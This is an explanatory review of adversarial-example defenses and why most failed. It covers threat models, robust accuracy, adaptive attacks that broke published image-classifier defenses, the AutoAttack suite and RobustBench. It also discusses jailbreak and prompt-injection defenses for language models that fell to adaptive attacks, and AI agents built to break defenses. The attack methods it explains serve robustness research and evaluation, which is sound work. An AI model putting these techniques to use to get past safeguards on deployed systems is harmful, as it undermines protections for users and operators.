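# Broken adversarial defenses compared with other failures of replication and evaluation

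## Adversarial defenses, robustness claims and the meanings of replication

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a machine learning model get it wrong. A defense is a training method, model change or filter that its developers claim will keep the model correct on such inputs. Researchers have published thousands of papers on the subject since the early 2010s, and the defenses have a poor record. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a methods guide by people who build defenses and people who break them, that most proposed defenses are soon shown to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

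Psychologists, biologists and medical researchers have similarly repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the published result. Machine learning also has other failures, such as test answers that leak into the training data. Whether these are all the same kind of failure depends on what the original authors claimed and what the second team did, and describing both requires some vocabulary.

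### An image, a budget and an attacker

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye starts with a photograph of a cat that Inception v3, an image classifier, labels correctly. He picks an arbitrary wrong label, "guacamole", and searches for the small change to the pixels that most raises the model's probability for it. The search follows the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that favors "guacamole", then reduces any change from the original that exceeds a set limit. After 100 steps, the model labels the picture "guacamole" with high probability, although no pixel value has changed by more than 2/255 of its range and the picture looks the same as before.

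Rotating this picture stops it from fooling the model. Athalye therefore repeats the search over many random rotations at once and lets each color value change by up to 8/255. After 300 steps, the model classifies the picture as guacamole at any tilt up to 45 degrees either way. Digital images usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight units on that scale, or about 3 percent. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small test images.

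Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can fool a model. Suppose part of a model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight of average size *m* and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, each in the direction that raises the total, raises it by ε*mn*. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs even if each shift stays the same size, and Athalye's cat consists of 268,203 color values. The weakness has persisted through many generations of models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used techniques known for more than a decade to make commercial AI systems describe a subtly altered picture as something else. The change does not have to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and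 Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that the definition depends on the intent to cause a mistake.

A claim that a model resists such changes means little without a stated threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and may alter. For the cat, the attacker's goal might be any wrong label or a particular one, and the limit might be 8/255 per color value. The limit has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. A limit of half the range would let an attacker turn every picture into the same gray rectangle, and no classifier could then tell the pictures apart.

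Most defense research assumes white-box access, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where designers expect the enemy to know the method and keep only a replaceable key secret. A defense may likewise draw fresh random numbers each time it runs, but it may not rely on its design staying secret.

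The attacker must also stay within the threat model. If defense authors claim robustness to changes of a certain size under one measure of distance, an attacker who succeeds with a different kind of change has learned something useful but has not broken the defense. Breaking it means showing that it does much worse within the claimed threat model than its authors reported. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a stated threat model, a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

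### Robust accuracy and why attacks only bound it

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change the threat model allows. For *n* test inputs *x* with correct labels *y*, a classifier *f* and a set Δ of allowed changes δ, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

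The bracket is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum takes the worst outcome for each input, and the sum averages these outcomes. An image scores zero if even one change out of trillions makes the model wrong.

This makes measuring robust accuracy very different from measuring ordinary accuracy. A few thousand random test images give a fair estimate of an average, but random trials seldom find a rare worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a tester who tries a million random cases has less than a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a failure. Testing every allowed image is also impossible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of candidates can have nearly 3,800 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for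 defenses, that for the usual kinds of allowed change the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it infeasible at scale in practice.

Researchers test defenses by running attacks, which are search procedures like Athalye's. If an attack finds a change that makes the model misclassify an image, the model is not robust on that image, but if it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed. The accuracy measured after any finite set of attacks is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can alter the model's answer on particular inputs, so it gives a lower bound, often a very low one.

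Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain the statistical consequence in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so it may be too high or too low but is right on average. The loss under a particular attack, however, can only underestimate the true risk, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. A larger test set doesn't remove this bias. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true risk and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and a high score may reflect either obscurity or strength.

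In an invented example of how to compute the bound, a model correctly classifies ten images and is then tested with three attacks that all stay within the threat model.

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 70% |
| C | 8, 9 | 80% |
| Best attack for each image | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The average over the three attacks is 70 percent, and the strongest single attack leaves 60 percent. Neither figure describes what an attacker can do. Someone with all three attacks tries each of them on image 8, finds that C works, and uses C there, and then uses B on image 5. Only image 10 survives. Taking the worst case for each image before averaging gives 10 percent, and even that is an upper bound, since a fourth attack might fool image 10. In general

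$$\operatorname{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a}\ \le\ \min_{a}\,\operatorname{mean}_{x},$$

where *x* runs over images and *a* over attacks, so the order of the two operations matters and only the left side gives the tighter bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a note on a library of attack code, pushes the arithmetic to its limit: with *n* images and *n* attacks, each of which fools a different image, the strongest single attack reports an error of 1/*n* while the true error is 100 percent. Real attacks overlap a good deal more than that. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image figure while conceding that the strongest single attack often lands close to it.

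Averaging over attacks does more harm in practice. In 2019 Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, and ranked defenses by their average success against all the attacks. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that the ranking favored a defense that earlier attacks had shown to be weaker than a rival under every distance measure. Some of the averages also mixed threat models, so a score of 60 percent meant a 60 percent chance of stopping an attacker who picks a threat model at random, picks an attack at random, and gives up if it fails.

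### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is the same for every defense, while an adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works. Static attacks are easy to run and make defenses easy to compare, but they were tuned on older models, and a new defense may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness. For instance, it may hide the gradient that the attack follows, which is called gradient masking.

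DEEPSEC was even further from a real test, because its developers computed adversarial examples on undefended models and then ran them against the defended ones. Carlini compares this to judging one cipher with the exact attack that breaks another. The developers presented the test as a white-box evaluation, which it is not, though it may measure how well attacks transfer between models.

The distinction now matters beyond images. Developers of chatbots and AI agents try to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out help the developers meant the model to refuse, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material the model reads. A static test of these defenses uses a fixed list of known attack texts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead reports attacks tuned to each of 12 recent defenses. These attacks bypassed the defenses, with success rates above 90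 percent for most, although the majority of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defenses that did best on static tests let through up to 50 percent of attacks once the attacker could watch the outcome and revise.

A weak adaptive attack, like any weak attack, gives only a loose upper bound on a defense's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defenses, whose authors had nearly all included an adaptive evaluation.

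Adversarial training, the best-known defense method, generates adversarial examples against a model as it learns, and trains the model to classify them correctly. How well this works depends on the attack used to generate the examples, because a model trained only against a weak attack often fails against a stronger one.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness of a conclusion

Scientists use several terms for repeating a study and do not agree on their meanings. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) offers definitions that separate the cases well. Reproduction means asking the same question with the same data and the same analysis. Testing robustness, which in this sense has nothing to do with attackers, means asking the same question of the same data with other reasonable analyses. Replication means asking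 the same question with independent data. In computing, where the "data" include programs, replication also covers a second team writing its own implementation from scratch.

Much published work follows other conventions. The Center itself, a nonprofit that runs large repeat studies, had called studies that collected new data "reproducibility projects". Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found groups using the terms "in utter contradiction with each other". The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, once defined "reproduced" and "replicated" the opposite way round from most other sciences, then swapped the definitions (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, sorted 101 machine learning papers on reproducibility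 into eight topics. The largest, at about 20 percent, was how to decide which of two models is better. Only 16 percent dealt mainly with whether a different team with different code or data could get the same result.

An attacker usually takes a defense's released model and the same test images and changes only the procedure that looks for errors. In the Center's terms, this is closest to a robustness check, which applies a different analysis to the same data. But if a psychologist tries ten reasonable analyses and one removes the effect, the result is mixed, whereas one successful attack out of ten is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Attackers must still reproduce the defense first, because they cannot attack one that will not run. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that examined the defenses from a leading 2018 conference spent five times longer re-implementing them than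 attacking them.

### Overclaiming

Overclaiming means drawing a conclusion stronger than the test supports. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to detect overclaiming in machine learning papers, and observe that such claims are rarely outright false. Their definition is more useful than their scores, which language models produced and two human raters checked on only 30 claims each.

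Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public benchmarks on which researchers rank models by average score across many tasks. For each pair among the top models, Oh tested whether the higher-ranked one led by more than a small margin relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60 percent of the tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the pairs, the higher-ranked model failed at least one test. Failing one of three tests is easy, and models next to each other on a leaderboard are bound to be close. But a reader who sees "state of the art" will tend to assume that the model passes all three, and so can be misled even when every reported score is accurate.

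Defense authors are particularly at risk of fooling themselves, since they have usually spent months making attacks fail. When an attack fails, the defense may work or they may have set the attack up badly, and the two look alike from the outside. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is yourself, and advise authors at this point to try as hard as they can to defeat their own work.

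### The claim that no attack works

A typical defense paper reports that certain attacks failed and concludes that the model is robust, which is a claim about every allowed change to the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this claim with unusual care in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that if a model's loss is small for all allowed changes, then by definition no allowed attack will fool it. As evidence that the loss was small for all of them, they restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that it reached much the same loss every time. They also acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist, and they published their code and invited others to attack the models.

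If a second team runs a defense paper's attacks on the same model and gets the same accuracy, the figure is reproducible, but the claim of robustness may still be false, because an attack that was too weak the first time is still too weak the second time. An independent re-implementation can even introduce errors that weaken the attack further, which makes every defense tested with it look better. DEEPSEC re-implemented a standard attack and reported that it fooled one model 30.4 percent of the time, while Carlini's version reached 66 percent on the same model.

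A new attack tests the robustness claim itself. Anyone can check an altered image that fools the model by running the model on it, and each such image permanently lowers the upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. A failed attack gives the claim a little support, and the amount depends on how good the attack was.

Most claims in psychology or medicine are about averages, which one contrary case does not refute. Researchers who repeat such studies also usually try to follow the original design, while an attacker departs from it wherever that might help break the defense. The main question in comparing the fields is therefore what changes when the person repeating a test is trying to make the claim fail.

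## What happened when other researchers attacked published defenses

Researchers have several times collected published defenses and tried to break every one. They get each defense running, adopt the threat model its authors stated, design an attack, and report how much accuracy remains or how far the attack had to change the images. Three such studies, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, make up most of the record for image classifiers. Carlini is an author of all three, so they reflect the interests of a small group of researchers as well as the state of the field.

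### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make models classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers had turned to what looked like an easier task, building detectors that flag manipulated images so that the system can reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the approach. They could not get the original code for seven of the ten, even after writing to the authors, so they rebuilt those defenses themselves.

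They considered three attackers who differ in what they know. The first doesn't know that a detector exists and only tries to fool the classifier. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but has to train a copy on different data, attack the copy, and hope the attack also works on the original.

Six of the ten schemes did much worse than originally reported, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner had only replaced the simple attacks in the original papers with a stronger, iterative one they had published earlier. One detector, which examines the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 percent of the examples made by simple attacks. It caught 81 percent of those made by the stronger attack, while rejecting 28 percent of ordinary images. This detector was hard to train, and a better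 copy might have scored higher, though Carlini and Wagner's copy did match the published 99 percent on simple attacks.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool two models at once. Carlini and Wagner turned this into an ordinary attack on a single model. Let the classifier give each class *k* a raw score $s_k(x)$, and let the detector give the image a score $d(x)$ that is positive when it takes the image to be adversarial. They defined a combined classifier that keeps all the original scores and adds one more class, "adversarial", whose score is

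$$s_{\text{adv}}(x)=\bigl(1+d(x)\bigr)\,\max_k s_k(x).$$

The additional class outscores all the others when the detector's score is positive, and the classifier's usual answer wins when it is negative. Any change that makes the combined classifier choose a wrong class from the original list therefore both fools the classifier and evades the detector. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, one detector had caught 98 percent of the examples made by an attacker unaware of it. The attack on the combined model evaded it every time, and the average distance from the original images rose only slightly, from 2.05 to 2.31.

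Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference and traced it to the edges of the images, where natural digits almost always have pixels of exactly zero and adversarial ones do not. They found no such difference on the color photographs of CIFAR-10.

The detector that held up best runs the classifier 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed because the detector still caught 60 percent of the examples. They found that the quantity they were optimizing varied too widely in size for the search to work. They then rewrote the attack to fool many fixed copies of the randomized network at once, and it succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about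 five times larger than for an undefended model, but they were still invisible. The paper's abstract reports that all ten schemes "can be defeated", while the body describes this one as not completely broken.

### The defenses from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took their next sample from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they examined all nine accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed to stop only attackers without access to the model. One team told them it had not meant its method as a defense, although it had argued that attackers could not easily evade the method.

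The attackers used the same dataset, distance measure and limit on perturbation size as each original paper, so that any successful attack would count as breaking the defense.

Seven of the nine defenses hid the gradient in some way. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially. The table gives some of their figures. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. Attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each color value by at most 0.031, or about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, where the limit was half that.

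| Defense | Images | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

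Thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. Input transformations alter the picture before the model sees it, for instance by rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs. PixelDefend uses a generative model to nudge each image toward a more typical one. Random resizing and padding gives a slightly different answer each time, so Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong all ten times. The zero in that row therefore doesn't come from lucky draws.

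The partially broken defense was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that this principle gives no protection, because some images the generator can produce are themselves adversarial, and a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged. The real version is imperfect and does change them, so this attack failed against it, but a different attack worked on 45 percent of the images.

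The robustness claim for adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, held up. After every attack the team tried, the method still classified 47 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the 0.031 limit. The combination of thermometer encoding and adversarial training, in the second row of the table, did worse than adversarial training alone. The developers of the combined model had trained it against a weak attack.

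The claim for cascade adversarial training, a variant of adversarial training, also held up. The paper reported only 16 percent accuracy under a strong attack, at a perturbation limit where ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70 percent. The number was accurate, but few people would want to use the defense.

### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

After these studies, more defense authors tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in the 2017 sample to a third in the 2018 sample and nearly all by 2020. Defense authors also published their code or supplied it on request for all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study.

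Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had been accepted at one of three leading machine learning conferences and that clearly illustrated some idea. When two defenses relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they chose only one. They published results for every defense they chose, including several that did turn out to fail in the same way. Before publication, they wrote to all thirteen teams behind the defenses and offered code or adversarial examples so that the teams could check the attacks. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

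Every defense did worse than originally reported, and most did no better than a model without the defense. One that deliberately scrambles the gradient had a published accuracy of 50 percent when combined with adversarial training, and the new attack reduced this to 0.16 percent. The accuracy of another, built on error-correcting codes, fell from 57 percent to under 5 percent. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the project, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved over the two previous years. He counted only three of the thirteen papers without an adaptive attack, which he called a big improvement, but he thought almost all of the adaptive attacks were still done incorrectly.

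The pattern reached language models in 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* examined twelve defenses. The study was by 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and the USENIX Security conference accepted it for 2026.

### A fault of method

In 2018 the attackers had to develop techniques for getting useful gradients out of defenses that hid them. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that they could build better attacks entirely from well-known tools, and concluded that the problem with defense evaluations was "methodological rather than technical".

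One defense that Tramèr and colleagues attacked trains several networks together and encourages them to disagree about the wrong answers, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. The original paper reported 48.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against small perturbations of at most 0.01. It had tested many attacks, but several were closely related and took only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original evaluation code and tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Taking 50 steps reduced it to 20 percent, 250 steps to 10 percent, and running the attack three times on each image to 7 percent. They then added a different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that already fools the model and works back toward the original. Repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to zero. That last attack did not exist when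 the defense was published, but the original evaluation could have reached 7 percent with the attack it already included.

The error-correcting defense failed because of a numerical problem. Its code computed an exponential and then took a logarithm, which in theory changes nothing but in a computer can erase small differences and leave the gradient useless. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and used a more suitable loss function, accuracy under attack fell below 20 percent. Standard refinements to the attack brought it below 5 percent.

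Although the attacks used known tools, they were not easy to design. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. For each one, they read the paper and the code, guessed where the original test might have gone wrong, and revised the attack until it worked. They describe one team as seeming to have "done everything right", and at first expected its defense to hold. This defense gives each class its own detector, trained to reject manipulated images of other classes. The team's own adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only one of them mattered, and so wasted part of the change it was allowed to make to the image. Fixing this cut accuracy from 55 to 37 percent in one version of the defense and from 30 to 11 percent in another.

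Carlini's post is harsher than the paper. He wrote that the new defenses failed in the same way as those from 2018, by making the gradient hard to follow, even though their authors had argued at length that they had avoided this. His description fits many of the thirteen defenses, but not the one with a detector for each class, in which Tramèr and colleagues saw no sign of gradient masking.

### AI agents as attackers

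If attackers mostly need known tools and patience, AI agents might be able to do the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure this. They searched more than 600,000 papers from the previous ten years and found 1,652 that might describe a defense against adversarial examples. They narrowed these by hand to 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most still did not run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 clean versions of known defenses that Google researchers had written as exercises for a self-study course.

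An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images without exceeding a limit on the size of the changes. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this without human judgment, which is part of the reason for choosing the task.

In the first *AutoAdvExBench* results, from March 2025, the best agent on real research code broke 11 of the 51 defenses. Another agent broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the real defenses. In the conference version later that year, the strongest combination of agents broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best single model listed for real code, broke 30 percent.

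Some defenses may have survived only because the models could not run them properly. The agent that broke 11 of the 51 defenses got only 31 to accept an image and return an answer, and got a usable gradient from 22. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The benchmark's developers also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so breaking a defense in the benchmark does not prove that the original method fails.

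These scores are also for models from mid-2025, which newer models surpassed long ago. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and proposes that any new defense should at least withstand such attacks.

### Why the breaks give no failure rate

The three studies together do not show that nearly all defenses fail. Only the 2018 study covered every paper of a certain kind from one source, and it covered only nine. Even if those nine were a random sample of similar defenses, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent.

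The 2020 sample cannot give a rate, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses to illustrate ideas and took only one per idea. AutoAdvExBench, which also selected for variety, found dozens of variants of adversarial training that differ only in training details. These descend from the one method whose claim held up in 2018, so a count of every published paper might well show more survivors than a sample of distinct ideas does.

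Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. Carlini complains that conferences seem to accept a defense only if its authors claim that it works under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that they reject good papers with narrower claims. If he is right, accepted defenses fail more often than a fair sample of the field would. Failed attacks are also hard to publish, and the AutoAdvExBench team notes that researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defense a contribution. Published attacks therefore tend to come in batches, from people who expected to succeed. The same team counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective, but most published defenses have never faced a determined outside attacker.

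It can also be unclear whether a partially broken defense still helps. One of the thirteen, mixup inference, blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. The original evaluation reported about 57 percent accuracy under an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9 percent. The same model scored 42.5 percent without blending, only 1.4 points less, and they thought further attacks would probably lower the defense's accuracy again.

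ME-Net is a less clear-cut case. It deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues cut its accuracy from 35 to 15 percent. With adversarial training added, their attack cut it from 50 to 32 percent, which is lower than adversarial training achieves by itself. Yet when they attacked the underlying classifier without the deletion step, they could not get its accuracy below 10 percent, although it had no adversarial training. They called this "quite remarkable" and took it as some support for the developers' idea that training on damaged pictures makes a model slightly more robust. They do not claim the techniques have no merit, only that anyone who claims a benefit has to show it against a strong adaptive attack.

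### Normal progress or repeated mistakes

Some people see this record as security research working as it should. Cryptographers publish ciphers so that others will attack them, and trust the ones that survive. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defenses for AI systems that look up documents before answering, describes the pattern of defenses failing only under adaptive attack as "not new to security" and points to a decade of the same cycle in machine learning. On this view, a defense paper is a conjecture, and researchers should expect many defenses to fail as they find the few good ones. Adversarial training is the best example, since its developers' claim held up when others attacked it. The 2018 attacks also fit this view, because they produced techniques that the 2020 team used as standard tools.

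A counterargument is that a break counts as progress only if someone learns something from it. Carlini found no deep new lesson in how the thirteen defenses were broken in 2020. In his view, the researchers who proposed them had not evaluated them properly. Even the 2018 techniques were partly extensions of older ones. For example, to get past steps with no gradient, Athalye and colleagues generalized a shortcut that other researchers had described in 2013 for training neural networks. Designers learn what to guard against when a new kind of attack breaks a cipher, but when a defense fails because it was tested with ten attack steps instead of 250, they mostly learn to run more steps.

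The reply fits the later evidence better, because researchers in neighboring areas often did not apply what each round of breaks had shown about how to test a defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injection and reports that fixed tests often overestimate how well the defenses work, a finding it relates to the image-defense breaks of 2018 and 2020. In October 2026 *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reported the same mistake in research on model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs private training data from a trained model. Developers of these defenses had altered the gradients that attacks follow but tested only with fixed attacks at fixed settings. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

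## Fixed attack suites and leaderboards, compared with reused test sets

Few people can design a good new attack for each defense, but anyone can run an attack suite, a fixed set of attacks used on every model. Other areas of machine learning have long worked in a similar way, with thousands of researchers scoring their models on one shared set of test images. Many of them feared that this reuse would make the scores unreliable. When they checked, they found little damage, but attack suites have held up less well.

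### AutoAttack

The usual suite is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They designed it to leave the user nothing to adjust. They started from projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack that works like Athalye's search on the cat photograph. The user of PGD has to choose how far to move at each step, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with steps twice as long as the permitted change. At set checkpoints, it halves the step length if fewer than 75 percent of recent steps increased the model's loss or if the best result has stopped improving, then resumes from the best image so far. Auto-PGD's only remaining setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

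PGD can also fail because of the loss it tries to increase. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000, its decisions stay the same, but it may become so certain of them that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every color value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. They therefore devised a loss that ignores scale. For raw scores *z*, correct class *y*, and classes π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on in order of score, it is

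$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies both by that number, so the ratio stays the same.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with the usual loss, then with a version of the new loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. It also runs two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Square Attack uses no gradient and tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks fools the model. The results for two published CIFAR-10 models show why Croce and Hein wanted such different attacks.

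| Accuracy left after | Model by Pang and colleagues | Model by Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Figure in the original paper | 31.4% | 52.4% |

Someone who tested the first model only with the usual loss would have thought it excellent. FAB did not fool the second model on any image the model had classified correctly.

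Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for every model but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. That model's developers had used an attack that took unusually heavy computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Among the 49 models that don't use randomness, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of one handwritten-digit classifier fell from 64 percent to zero. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47 to 44 percent, and several defenses with supposedly record results turned out to be weaker.

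Croce and Hein used the same settings for every deterministic model, so they got these drops without needing insight into any particular defense. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim that surviving it proves robustness.

### RobustBench

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defenses, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues accept only models that have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and do not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Defenses that break these rules often only make attacks harder to run, and no standard test works reliably on them. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model, so that the organizers can run the test themselves.

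The suite can overestimate the robustness of models that follow the rules, such as the model by Xiao and colleagues in the table above. That model uses the defense that deliberately scrambles the gradient, which Tramèr and colleagues later defeated. Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, did much better against it than the attacks that do. This was suspicious because an attack with more information should not do worse. When the organizers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the model's accuracy fell from 18.5 to 7.4 percent. They then made AutoAttack display a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest known accuracy for each model beside its suite score.

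In April 2026, the highest such figure for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was 73.71 percent, at the usual limit of 8/255. The model's developers used 300 million synthetic images for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the highest was 42.66 percent. For ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 models from the leaderboard, gives a top suite score of 62.12 percent. The newest of these models date from 2024. All the figures are upper bounds on the models' robust accuracy.

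### Gains that disappeared

Some researchers add a component to a model that others have already made robust. MeanSparse, for instance, removes small variations in a trained network's internal values, and SODEF adds a layer meant to cancel small disturbances. RobustBench lists both the original and the extended model, so readers can see how much the addition contributed.

| Addition and test set | Suite score with the addition | Lowest known figure with the addition | Lowest known figure for the original model |
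|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (top model) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (an older model) | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In all four cases the suite measured a gain of one to five points, but under an attack that took the addition into account, the extended model did slightly worse than the original. The attack on MeanSparse replaced the new component with a smoother stand-in when computing the gradient, and the attack on SODEF reused adversarial examples made for the original model. The additions may not have done any harm, since the original models might also lose a little to a new attack, but there is no longer evidence that they helped.

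RobustBench seems not to have flagged the MeanSparse entries. Its warning would not necessarily catch such a case, because it appears only when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. Readers who look only at the suite column will repeat the mistake. In July 2026 Bunzel's survey still named MeanSparse the most robust model on CIFAR-10, at 75.28 percent.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

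The additions in the table lost a few points, but a more ambitious defense lost most of its claimed robustness. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78 and 51 percent, well above the records at the time.

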